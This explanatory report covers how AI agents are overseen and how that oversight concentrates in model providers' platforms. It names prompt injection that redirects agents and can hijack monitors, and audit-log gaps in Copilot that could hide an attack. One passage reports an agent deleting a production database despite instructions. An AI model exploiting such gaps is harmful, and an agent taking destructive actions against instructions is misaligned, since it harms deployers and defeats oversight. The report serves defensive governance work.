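# Concentration of AI Agent Oversight in Model Providers' Platforms

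## What does overseeing an AI agent involve, and who can do it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on other systems with limited supervision. Whereas a chatbot only answers questions, an agent can work through a folder of invoices, look up the matching orders and send payments to the bank before anyone has checked the result. A company that uses agents needs to know what each one did and how many resources it consumed, and be able to stop it in time. Model providers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that develop AI models and sell access to them, increasingly sell systems for this oversight too. The same firm may then supply both an agent's model and the system for overseeing it.

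*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how hard and varied a system's goals are, how complex its surroundings are, how well it copes with the unexpected, and how much it does without human intervention. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) use a similar scale in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* and give an example from each end. A procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions with no approval in between rates high on every dimension, while a classifier that scores an application for a human to decide on rates low. The procurement agent, with the added power to schedule payments, will serve as a running example.

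### One pass through the loop

Such an agent is built around a language model, which can only output text. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* explains how that text leads to actions. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model replies with either an answer or a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. Software outside the model reads the request, runs the operation, and sends the model the conversation so far plus the result. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool request.

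Say the invoice is for €4,800 and cites order 7731. The model outputs a request to call an order-lookup tool with the number 7731. The company's code queries its database and returns the order, which is for 400 seals at €12 each. The model's next input contains both the invoice and the order. Their totals match, so the model outputs a request to schedule a payment of €4,800.

An AI model can request an action, but other software has to carry it out. In Anthropic's words, "the model never runs anything on its own". Whoever runs that software can have it check the request, refuse it, or wait for a person to decide. For most tools this is the customer, since the great majority of tool requests go to code that customers wrote and run themselves. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the model may use them several times before the customer's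 application receives anything. A managed agent platform goes further by hosting and running a customer's agents, including the loop that decides when to call the model and its tools. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes one such platform, which also stores the history of each run on the provider's side.

### Four functions and one invoice agent

Suppose a manufacturer runs the agent overnight. The manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work and answers for its use (or the customer, when the topic is buying). Its finance department lets the agent schedule payments of up to €10,000 by itself, but a person must approve anything larger and any payment to a bank account not already on file. Tonight the agent receives the €4,800 invoice for seals, a €48,000 steel invoice, and a €6,500 packaging invoice with new bank details. Overseeing this agent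 takes four functions: identity, metering, audit and guardrails.

Agent identity is a credential and record that tie an agent's actions to that agent, its permissions and the party it acts for. The manufacturer could simply lend its agent an accounts clerk's login to the order database, but the database would then record the agent's actions as the clerk's. A separate access token for each system is better, but *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that such tokens usually identify a user or device and cannot track one agent across services. Nothing would show that the same agent had used both the order database and the bank. The paper proposes an ID for each running instance of an AI system, consisting of a unique identifier and attached information, such as past incidents or the IDs of any sub-agents it started. The manufacturer's agent would carry one credential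 that names the agent, lists what it may do (read invoices and orders, schedule payments, never edit supplier records) and names the manufacturer as the party it acts for.

Metering means measuring what an agent consumes, for billing and for spending limits. Providers mainly measure the text that goes into and comes out of the model, in tokens, or fragments of words. Each pass resends the earlier conversation to the model, so the tenth pass carries the results of the previous nine, and reconciling an invoice in twelve passes can use far more than four times the tokens of reconciling one in three. Techniques such as caching reduce the cost of this repetition. Metering also lets the manufacturer cap model use at, say, €50 a night and have the agent stop there. This cap doesn't cover money the agent pays out, such as the €48,000 for steel, which a guardrail should limit.

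An audit log is a time-stamped record of what an agent, user or administrator did. For the steel invoice, it might show that the model requested the order at 02:14 and a payment at 02:15, and that a named finance manager approved the payment at 08:40. If someone had raised the agent's limit from €10,000 to €50,000 the previous afternoon, the log should show that too. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes logs ranging from high-level summaries to records of everything the agent does, with more detailed logs taking more storage and intruding more on privacy. It also notes that a tool's owner can keep its own log. The bank, for example, will have a record of the payment request but not of the reasoning or the order lookup that led to it.

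A guardrail is a rule or classifier that blocks, changes or holds for approval an agent's input, output or action. The payment for seals goes through, but the steel payment waits for the finance manager because of its size. The packaging payment also waits, and it needs close checking because new bank details are a common sign of invoice fraud. The document could also contain a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to redirect an agent that reads it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses an injected agent that drains its user's bank account as an example of what an "oversight layer" should catch. This layer consists of a monitoring system that detects when someone needs to step in and an interface that lets them do so.

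Holding payments for approval works only if the approver reads the requests. Shavit and colleagues worried that people who have to approve many actions quickly might do so without proper review. As a lighter check, they suggested logging actions for later review, which best suits actions that are easy to reverse. The €10,000 threshold gives up prior approval of smaller payments so that the finance manager has time to read the requests for larger ones. At €1,000, the manager might face fifty requests each morning and approve them without reading them.

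The functions depend on one another. A guardrail can't look up an agent's limit without identifying the agent, a spending cap depends on the meter, and an approval is of little use in a dispute unless the log ties it to a person and an exact payment. But a company could still have good guardrails and almost no audit trail. Chan and colleagues stress in the visibility paper that software can monitor and block actions in real time without storing any log, much as a chat filter can delete a message without keeping a copy.

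### Who could run them

At least five parties could take on some of this work, and they start from different positions.

| Party | Part in the invoice example | What it can see without asking anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops the model and answers each call to it | Everything the loop sends to the model, including invoice text and tool results; the whole run if it also hosts the loop |
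| Cloud host | Runs the machines | Computing use and traffic, from which it may infer more |
| Deployer | The manufacturer | Its own orders, approvals and bank account; the whole run if it operates the loop |
| Specialist vendor | Sells oversight software for agents from several suppliers | Whatever the manufacturer sends through it |
| External auditor | Checks the others' work | Nothing, until a contract or a law opens the records |

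Guardrails can exist in several of these places at once. Shavit and colleagues imagined a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers too late that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company operating the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have denied it the ability to buy things, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Because each party can blame the others afterwards, the white paper called for agreed duties for each.

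Writing a rule and enforcing it are also separate jobs. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, customers of its managed platform define the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent. On that platform, the manufacturer would still choose the €10,000 limit but would rely on Anthropic's software to enforce it.

Metering is less evenly shared, because a model provider has to count usage to bill for it, whereas the deployer can count only what passes through its own software. More parties can handle identity, since a credential could come from the manufacturer's staff directory, the cloud host's access system or the provider's platform. Every party can log the part of the agent's activity it sees. An external auditor can inspect all four functions, but if it ran one of them, it would end up reviewing its own work.

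The roles also overlap. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out computing and develop their own models, so each can be host and model provider to the same customer. They sell other firms' models as well. Anthropic's managed platform, for example, is available through both Amazon's cloud and Google's. Here "deployer" always means the organisation that puts the agent to work, such as the manufacturer. The research papers usually use the word for whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users, which may be a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

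Specialist vendors are the newest of the five. The research firm Forrester calls their product an "agent control plane". *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* lists what one should offer: an inventory of agents and their identities, policies and guardrails, monitoring, coordination between agents, and auditing. The list does not include metering, though Forrester does not present the list as complete. Forrester wants this oversight to be out-of-band, meaning that it runs outside the system that executes the agent and still works if that system fails. Forrester says existing control planes are largely inside individual vendors' ecosystems.

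An outside auditor may be a good alternative to having a provider check itself, but being outside doesn't guarantee that the auditor is independent or thorough. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat independence as a matter of degree, because an auditor may have to work from logs the provider controls, or may use an AI model from the same family as the agent's and share its blind spots. Chan and colleagues, in the infrastructure paper, cite TRUSTe (later TrustArc), which sold privacy certificates to websites and often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without.

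### Two meanings of concentration

"Concentration" here mainly means that one firm supplies both a model and the oversight of agents that run on it. The word usually refers to a market in which a few firms make most of the sales, but either kind of concentration can exist without the other. If thirty model providers of equal size each ran identity, metering, logs and guardrails for their own customers' agents, the market would not be concentrated in the usual sense, yet every customer would depend on the supplier of the model for evidence about what the model did. Conversely, two providers could share the whole market while all their customers ran oversight themselves or bought it elsewhere.

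Each can reinforce the other, however. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues considered a rule under which banks and other services accept only agents that carry identifiers from certified operators. The rule would help with accountability, but it would also narrow the market by pushing users towards the certified firms, whose logging might be excessive and whose agents might not suit them. If there were few such firms, relying on them more could worsen systemic risks.

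### The early proposals

Most of the parts of oversight described above had been proposed before managed agent platforms became common. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices, including human approval for large payments, a ledger of the agent's actions, automatic monitoring by a second AI system, and a unique identifier for each agent. They said that either the operator or the user could set up the monitoring. They also warned that a monitor built on the same model might double the cost of running the agent, that an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the monitor too, and that price competition could push operators to monitor less. They did not settle who should be responsible for which practice, and in their conclusion they asked scholars and practitioners to work this out.

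The visibility paper, from January 2024, assessed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It focused on agents that a company runs as a service, because that company already sees the agent's inputs and outputs and can attach an identifier, watch for trouble and keep a log with little extra machinery. This is still about the best argument for provider-run oversight. A footnote adds that the companies operating the most capable models at the time were also their developers, so a proposal addressed to operators in general applied in practice mostly to model providers. Chan and colleagues warned about concentrated power and called for further study before anyone put the measures into effect.

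The paper on IDs came closest to addressing the difficulty. Chan and colleagues wrote that for someone to rely on an agent's ID, it must arrive unaltered, come from its claimed author and belong to the agent that presents it. Encryption, digital signatures and similar tools can meet these conditions. The person must also trust the author, but Chan and colleagues left that condition out of scope, citing limited space and the complexity of the social questions involved. If the manufacturer's model provider issues the ID, the manufacturer, its bank and its auditor still need to decide whether to trust that provider.

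In their January 2025 infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues doubted that the market would supply as much oversight as society would want. They noted that major social media companies had not given users finer control over their feeds, and that some such controls could reduce advertising revenue. They reasoned that AI companies might likewise hesitate to let users limit an agent's purchases or its exposure to advertisements. They also expected compatibility problems. An ID system that fails to recognise a competitor's IDs is less useful to everyone, but it can benefit a dominant firm, much as a restaurant cannot take its Yelp profile to Google. They listed as research questions who should make the claims on an agent's certificate and who should see the information that oversight produces.

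Public bodies have since taken up parts of the agenda. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft project for NIST, the US standards agency. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST is still collecting comments. Identity is the better-developed part of the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, rates the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature.

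## How much oversight now runs on model providers' platforms, and why?

AI and cloud companies began selling agent platforms while public bodies were still collecting comments on standards. OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for building and managing agents, in February 2026, and Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents in April. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a joint service called Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents. Google, Microsoft and AWS also have their own platforms. A company can now buy most of its agent oversight from the firm that supplies its model, but it is much harder to establish how many companies do.

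### What each platform runs

OpenAI says one access system covers both employees and agents on Frontier. Each agent has its own identity, and the platform logs what the agent does. The agents can run on the customer's machines, in its cloud account or on OpenAI's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents*.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* describes how the two companies divide the work in their joint service. OpenAI supplies the models and the harness it built for its coding agent, Codex. A harness is the software around a model that runs the loop. AWS supplies identities, permissions and computing, partly through its own agent platform, AgentCore, which also works with other firms' models. For Anthropic and Google, the most detailed comparison is *Managed Agent Platforms* (Levi, 2026), which a security vendor published in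 July.

| Platform | Whose agents, and where they run | Identity and credentials | Guardrails | Audit records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents (Anthropic) | Claude only; the loop runs at Anthropic, tools there or at the customer | A vault stores logins, and a proxy adds them to requests | Each tool runs freely or asks first; optional list of allowed addresses | Anthropic keeps each session's history until the customer deletes it |
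| Frontier (OpenAI) | OpenAI's, the customer's and other firms'; at the customer or OpenAI | One identity per agent | Permissions for each task | Logs and monitoring on the platform |
| Bedrock Managed Agents (AWS and OpenAI) | OpenAI models, inside AWS | One AWS identity per agent | AWS permissions | Monitoring through AgentCore |
| AgentCore (AWS) | Any model or framework, on AWS | AWS's access system | Authorization rules | AWS's monitoring service |
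| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Google) | Google's, the customer's and other firms' | One certificate per agent | A gateway blocks unregistered tools; filters check content and intent | Logs and step-by-step traces in Google's cloud |
| Agent 365 (Microsoft) | Microsoft's, partners' and other firms' | Company accounts in Microsoft's directory, Entra | One set of controls across suppliers | One view across suppliers |

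On Claude Managed Agents, the same firm always supplies both the model and the platform's oversight. The same is true on Frontier when the agent is OpenAI's, and on Google's platform when the model is Google's. On Bedrock Managed Agents, a second company has its own view of the agent, though the two companies are partners selling a joint product.

David Weston, a Microsoft vice president for AI security, told the technology news site VentureBeat that the company's Agent 365 offers "a single control plane" for agents from many suppliers. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft has an advantage because many companies already use its office software, its cloud and Entra.

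Google's controls are the most formal of those Levi compared. Each agent gets a 24-hour certificate, and its access tokens work only with that certificate, so a thief can't use a copied token elsewhere. Another check compares each proposed action with rules written in ordinary language. In Google's example, a user asks for a calendar summary, the agent tries to send an email, and the check rejects it. The manufacturer could add a rule that its invoice agent must never change a supplier's bank details.

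Many of these products are unfinished. In July, Google still labelled the gateway and several other parts previews. Claude Managed Agents is in beta, and AWS calls the joint service a preview.

Each firm meters the usage it sells, but the units differ. For example, Anthropic counts tokens and running time, while Microsoft counts messages in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents.

### Tools on the customer's machines

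In May 2026 Anthropic introduced self-hosted sandboxes (*New in Claude Managed Agents*). A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's tools run code and open files. With this option, the sandbox runs on the customer's machines, but Anthropic still runs the agent loop.

Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains the steps. If the manufacturer runs its invoice agent this way, it starts a session, which Anthropic puts in a queue. A worker, a program on the manufacturer's own server, picks up the session. Claude, running at Anthropic, reads the €4,800 invoice and requests order 7731. The worker looks up the order in the manufacturer's database and sends the result to Anthropic, where it becomes part of Claude's next input. When Claude requests the payment, the worker carries that out too.

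The database stays behind the manufacturer's firewall, and the manufacturer decides which outside addresses the worker can reach. But Anthropic still receives the contents of the order, along with all other tool inputs and outputs. It also keeps the session history and the memory stores where the agent saves notes for later sessions.

Neither the provider nor the customer sees everything. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, the company does not inspect the customer's sandbox and can't see what the worker does with the material it receives. If a faulty worker reports that a payment went through when the bank rejected it, Anthropic's history will contain a successful payment, which the bank's records would contradict. An auditor at least has more than one record to compare, although each may have gaps.

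The split also lets the manufacturer enforce its €10,000 limit itself. Levi notes that Anthropic's permission settings do not cover custom tools, which the customer's own application runs. If the manufacturer builds its payment tool as a custom tool, it has to write the limit into its own code. This takes more work than changing a setting, but the limit then holds even if Anthropic's permission system fails.

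### Running the whole service

Until November, teams that wanted to run more than the sandbox in their own environment had to build the rest themselves. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta in which the customer also runs the harness and keeps the credentials and session history. Pogorelec's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) reported that the service can export a log of every step to the customer's existing monitoring tools. Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs, according to KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026). Deployers can therefore take back most of the identity, audit and guardrail functions.

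Customers can't host the model themselves, so whoever serves it still counts its use and receives the contents of each call. According to the documentation reviewed in *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026), calls made directly to Anthropic also carry three identifiers, for the session, agent and environment. These contain no names or content, but Anthropic can use them to attribute usage, and no setting turns them off. A customer can avoid sending them by buying access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

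Self-hosting is hard for a small firm. Customers have to install updates, secure the server and notice unusual use, all of which Anthropic does for the hosted service. They must also act within eight hours if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software, according to a report in *The New Stack* summarised in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026). A company with no engineers on call at night would struggle to meet that deadline.

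### Credentials that stay outside the agent

Claude Tag puts Claude into a company's Slack channels, where several people can give it work. An ordinary assistant uses the accounts of the one person it works for, but in a shared channel it isn't clear whose accounts to use. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes giving Claude its own accounts, which an administrator sets up. Each private channel has a separate identity with its own permissions, and public channels share one.

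Suppose the manufacturer adds Claude to a private finance channel and lets that channel's identity read the order database. When a clerk asks about order 7731, Claude sends a request without a password. At the network boundary, software outside the agent adds the finance channel's credential and forwards the request. The database returns the order and logs the access under Claude's account. The boundary software would have blocked a request to any address an administrator had not allowed.

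Because the agent never holds the password, a prompt injection can't make the agent reveal it, but could still make the agent misuse the access it has. Claude Managed Agents and Google's platform also attach credentials outside the agent. Pogorelec cautions that on Anthropic's platform this protection covers only "supported API calls" and tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to tools. Customers need to check how the agent logs in to anything else.

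Because access belongs to the channel rather than to a person, anyone in the finance channel can by default ask Claude to look up an order, even people who have no access to the database themselves. Anthropic concedes that this is unusual but thinks agents that work for a whole team need it. The database's log would show that Claude looked up the order, but the manufacturer would need Claude Tag's own records to find out which clerk had asked.

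OpenAI has had a similar problem with Workspace Agents, which run inside ChatGPT and are separate from Frontier. An employee can publish an agent that uses their own login, and colleagues may then be able to act through that login. Levi reports that OpenAI warns about this and recommends dedicated service accounts instead.

How much access to grant an AI agent is partly a commercial question. Anthropic writes that the teams who get the most out of Claude grant it generous access from the start and cut back later. This approach suits Anthropic as the seller, and it reverses the usual security advice to grant as little access as a task requires. But in the same article, Anthropic also advises starting with a few channels and reading the audit trail before granting more.

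### How many companies use these platforms

VentureBeat asked 56 firms in January 2026 and 70 in February, all with more than 100 employees, which platform they mainly used to run agents. Microsoft's share rose from 35.7% to 38.6%, OpenAI's from 23.2% to 25.7%, and Anthropic's from 0% to 5.7%, or four firms.

These samples are too small to show a trend. Even if the 70 firms were a random sample, Microsoft's true share could easily be 11 percentage points higher or lower, so a three-point rise could be chance. Anthropic's share could likewise be anywhere from about 2% to 14%.

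The survey also predates Claude Managed Agents, and it asked where firms ran their agents, not who oversaw them. A firm might build its agents in Copilot Studio but keep its own logs. The most common plan, at around 35%, was to combine a provider's tools with outside ones, and only a minority of firms expected to rely on a provider alone. The share choosing fully separate software, without any provider's tools, fell from 8.9% to 2.9%, or from five firms to two.

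In May, VentureBeat ran a larger survey of 132 technology leaders, according to a copy of its methodology on nextgengadgetsai (2026), but it was mainly about how reliably agents run and doesn't update the market shares. Companies' own figures don't show what share of agents run under a provider's oversight either. Axios reported at Frontier's launch that dozens of companies had adopted it, including Uber and State Farm. AWS's *ICYMI* (2026) reports that Bedrock has more than 225,000 active customers, but Bedrock is AWS's general service for using AI models, and many of those customers may not run agents at all.

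### Why companies hand oversight over

Using a provider's platform saves a lot of work. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* lists what a team would otherwise have to build before launching an agent, including sandboxes, credential management, permissions and a trace of each step. Anthropic says its platform cuts this work from months to days. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) similarly argued that agents already reason well and that running them reliably is the harder part.

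Both companies sell a solution to this problem, but customers report it too. The small firm Every used to run dozens of agents on rented machines, and its staff had to fix crashes by hand and renew expired logins. It then moved to Anthropic's platform, according to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026). The Executive Brief's *Enterprises aren’t failing models* reports that 77% of firms in VentureBeat's May survey spent engineering time on this kind of upkeep.

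The upkeep continues after launch because models change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) explains that harnesses "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own", which go out of date as the model improves. A provider can test a new model with its harness before release and update the harness for every customer at once. In Anthropic's internal tests on producing structured files, its platform raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points over a standard loop. Anthropic can also install a security fix once on the hosted service, whereas every self-hosting customer has to install it separately.

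Safe defaults should help small firms most, since these firms may never change them. But the defaults Levi found were uneven. OpenAI's Workspace Agents need approval before any action that changes data in a connected app, and Google's gateway blocks unregistered tools. On Claude Managed Agents, tools that connect through MCP need approval, but the built-in tools don't, and the sandbox can reach almost any internet address. Anthropic recommends restricting those addresses before using an agent for real work. A small firm that never read this advice would be less safe than it might expect.

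The provider can also see patterns that no single customer can. If an attacker hides the same instructions in invoices to two hundred companies, each company sees one strange invoice, but the provider might notice that they match. It can compare how its model behaves across many kinds of work. This is a strong reason to involve the provider in oversight, but not to have it run everything. A customer that hosts its own agents and buys Claude directly from Anthropic still sends Anthropic the text of every call, and Anthropic's safety classifiers screen those calls. Anthropic does not see much of the surrounding record, such as who approved a payment.

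### The case for oversight outside the loop

In support of its call for out-of-band oversight, Forrester points out that companies already separate control from execution elsewhere. Airbnb tests changes to its services under guardrails that run outside those services and halt an experiment when its results drift too far. At JPMorgan, a group independent of the teams that build AI models validates and monitors them. (Forrester has its own stake here, since it sells research on the market for such products.)

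Both cases support separation, but each company separated two of its own systems or teams and didn't need an outside supplier. A model provider could do the same, and Anthropic partly has. Its harness, session history and stored passwords sit outside the sandbox, so an attacker who takes over a tool inside the sandbox does not automatically reach them. This protects the manufacturer against a hijacked agent, but it doesn't help if the harness fails or if the manufacturer doubts Anthropic's account of what happened. In those cases the manufacturer needs a control of its own, such as a payment tool that enforces the €10,000 limit or a standing instruction to its bank.

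Okta, which manages logins for businesses, made a similar argument about identity in response to Frontier's launch. It argued that a company should not rely on its model provider as its main security auditor, and warned that an identity system tied to OpenAI's platform would miss agents that staff built elsewhere. Okta recommends a neutral identity layer, which it sells. OpenAI says Frontier can manage other firms' agents, so whether it would miss them depends on how well it does this and whether staff register them. The objection to a provider auditing itself applies either way. But a neutral vendor would be another company to depend on, and if every agent logged in through Okta, an outage there could stop them all.

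### When two sets of rules disagree

On a provider's platform, the customer's rules operate alongside the provider's. Soon after the launch of Claude Managed Agents, VentureBeat warned that an agent could get conflicting instructions from the company using it and from Anthropic's software. It thought this most likely where customers can control the agent only by writing more instructions.

Instructions are also a weak control in themselves. Rania Khalaf of WSO2, which sells software for managing agents, told VentureBeat about an agent that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. An agent without permission to delete the database could not have done so, whatever its instructions.

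A provider's rules and a customer's rules combine easily when they only block actions, since an action has to pass both sets. If Anthropic forbids something that the manufacturer allows, it doesn't happen. Conflicts are harder to resolve when a provider's rule causes something that the customer's rule forbids.

Vonk found a possible example in the documentation for self-hosted Managed Agents. If a safety classifier declines a request to Claude, the default setting lets another Claude model answer, possibly a less capable one. Anthropic chooses that model, and the switch appears in the session history but isn't otherwise reported. Suppose the manufacturer has tested one model on its invoices and allows only that model to schedule payments. If an invoice for industrial chemicals triggers the classifier, a weaker model may finish the job, which keeps the work going but breaks the manufacturer's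 rule. The manufacturer can turn off the fallback with one setting if it knows the fallback exists.

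## What do provider-held logs show, and how can they be checked?

A switch between models appears only in the session history, so the manufacturer needs to know how far it can rely on that record. The log may have missed an event, or someone may have altered it later. Coverage is the range of activity a log records, and integrity means that nobody has altered the log since, so improving integrity does not improve coverage.

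Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a firm that runs verification software. The firm had to exclude 82 of the 3,413 public web addresses in its register because its software might not have read the whole page. In 74 of those cases, the software had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. A digital signature on such a reading would be valid but would cover only the first part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out.

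### Claude Cowork's missing records

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent for office work that can read and edit an employee's files and use connected services. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) said that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which a company's software uses to fetch activity records from Anthropic. It told companies that needed an audit trail not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Cowork stored conversation histories on employees' computers, and administrators could not export them.

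Customers could get some records by having Claude Cowork stream events to a collector, a server that the customer runs, through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending operational data between systems. In April, Anthropic added events for tool calls, files read or changed, and whether each action was approved manually or automatically, according to *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. Anthropic's current help page still warns that this stream "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes".

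One reason may be that the stream contains little by default. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, current versions leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs unless the company using Cowork turns them on. An auditor could see that a lookup succeeded but not which order Claude looked up. The company can't turn on this content for sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app.

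Once an event reaches the company's collector, Anthropic can't change it. But Anthropic's software creates the event, so a fault there could leave both companies without a record. A gap in the event numbers can reveal some missing events, but Anthropic restarts the numbering when a paused session resumes, so losing the last few events before the pause would leave no gap.

Anthropic added full session transcripts to the Compliance API for customers on its Enterprise plan. *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) dates the beta for cloud sessions to 3 August and the beta for sessions on employees' computers to 11 August. Both left beta on 26 August. A transcript contains the user's prompts, Claude's answers, and tool calls with their results.

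Anthropic captures the local sessions on its own servers as requests arrive, so the record no longer depends on an employee's laptop. Because Anthropic also serves the model, it can detect some false history. Each request resends the earlier conversation, so altered software on the laptop could insert a message in which Claude appears to have checked a supplier's bank details. Anthropic compares such messages with the responses it captured and marks any it can't match as unverified.

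### What Anthropic's records leave out

Transcripts of local sessions show what Claude received and returned, not everything that happened on the computer. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes several omissions that would matter to someone investigating an invoice.

| Missing from the transcript | What an investigator might not see |
|---|---|
| Activity that never reaches Anthropic | A script that changes a payment file without reporting the change |
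| The model's reasoning, the system prompt and tool definitions | The standing instructions Claude had about payment limits |
| Images and PDFs, which leave only a placeholder | New bank details on a scanned invoice |
| Text beyond 10,000 bytes in a tool input or result, unless the customer asks for up to about 1 MiB | The end of a long supplier list |

Some sessions are missing altogether. These include sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that run in the cloud, use an API key or reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Local sessions are also missing if they are covered by an agreement that Anthropic will retain no data. Even when a gap is visible, its cause can be unclear, because Anthropic uses the label "not captured" both when it has no content and when it withholds the content from the Compliance API under its data policies.

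The Compliance API also has to be on. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* explains that the activity feed does not record ordinary events while the API is off, and that those events cannot be recovered later. The feed does record who switched the API off and when.

The Compliance API records less about agents that companies build themselves on the Claude Platform. When Anthropic extended the API to that platform in March, its *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) said that the API "does not log inference activities", meaning exchanges with the model. The current FAQ confirms that customers can't use it to retrieve prompts or responses for work that uses an API key. The manufacturer could find out who created its invoice agent's key, but it would need the session history in Claude Managed Agents or a log of its own to see what the agent asked to pay. Since 14 October,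 it has also been able to export traces of API requests and Managed Agents sessions through OpenTelemetry, in beta.

How long the evidence lasts depends on the product:

| Record | How long Anthropic makes it available |
|---|---|
| Activity feed | Six years |
| Downloadable audit log | The past 180 days |
| Transcripts of local sessions | Six years, or a period the customer sets |
| The same transcripts for organisations set up for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | 30 days, or less if the customer sets a shorter period |
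| Transcripts of Cowork in the cloud | No default limit |
| Claude Tag transcripts | No default limit, but removing the channel deletes them |

A customer that handles health data has a month to copy a local transcript before it expires. On Claude Tag, a manufacturer that deletes its finance channel in Slack would also delete the transcripts of what Claude did there, so it should export them first.

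Anthropic can also change what old records display. On 24 September, it removed file names, project document names and artifact titles from the activity feed, including from events it had already recorded. It announced the change, and a customer with broader access can still look up a name from its ID. But a company that wanted the original version of the feed would have needed its own copy.

### The Copilot logging failures

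Customers can plan around logging gaps that the provider documents, but they may not discover other gaps until after an incident. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed such a gap in the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents. Normally, when Copilot summarised a file, the audit log recorded that it had accessed the file for the user. If the user asked it not to link to the file, Copilot still gave the summary, but the log didn't record the access.

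An employee who planned to join a competitor could have used this flaw to read files without leaving the usual trace. The trace could also go missing by accident. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* says Korman was only trying to generate log entries to test a product when he encountered the flaw. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had found and disclosed it about a year earlier.

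Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it in August, but told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* likewise reported that Microsoft had told neither those affected nor the public. Customers therefore had no warning that their existing logs might be incomplete. Neither the fix nor any protection against later tampering could supply the missing entries.

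Less than two weeks after that fix, Datadog Security Labs reported another gap, this time in Copilot Studio, in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026). Its researchers created a test agent, changed its login and logging settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours, compared the log with Microsoft's list of events it should contain, and found that four kinds of event were missing.

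Together, these omissions could have hidden an attack. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off conversation logging, published the new version and extracted its data anonymously. Neither the changes nor the conversation would have appeared in the logs.

Microsoft fixed the logging of all four events by early October, but in November Datadog Security Labs found two missing again. Microsoft worked on another fix, and in March 2026 its engineers said they could not reproduce the remaining problem. Datadog sells software that analyses such logs, so it benefits from publicity about missing events, but other companies can repeat its test. The manufacturer could schedule a harmless €1 payment after each platform update and check that every expected record appears. One successful test wouldn't be enough, because two of the events disappeared again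 after a fix.

### Making later changes visible

A tamper-evident log lets someone detect any later change to a record. Most designs use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. The same data always produces the same code, and even a small change produces a different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a code.

Take four records from the night of the steel invoice:

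1. At 02:14, the agent looks up the steel order.
2. At 02:15, it requests a payment of €48,000.
3. At 08:40, the finance manager approves the payment.
4. At 08:41, the payment tool sends it to the bank.

In a hash chain, the software hashes record 1, then hashes the resulting code together with record 2, and so on, so each code depends on the one before it. If someone later changes €48,000 to €84,000 in record 2, the codes for records 2, 3 and 4 all change, and an auditor who kept the last code will notice. But to check record 2 against that code, the auditor has to process every later record, which is slow in a log with millions of entries.

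A Merkle tree makes this faster by combining hashes in pairs. The software hashes the four records separately to get *h*1 to *h*4. It then hashes *h*1 and *h*2 together to get *h*12, and *h*3 and *h*4 together to get *h*34. Finally, it hashes *h*12 and *h*34 together to get the root, a single code for the whole log. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Code | Input | Original | After the change to €84,000 |
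|---|---|---|---|
| *h*1 | Record 1 | 3f9c | 3f9c |
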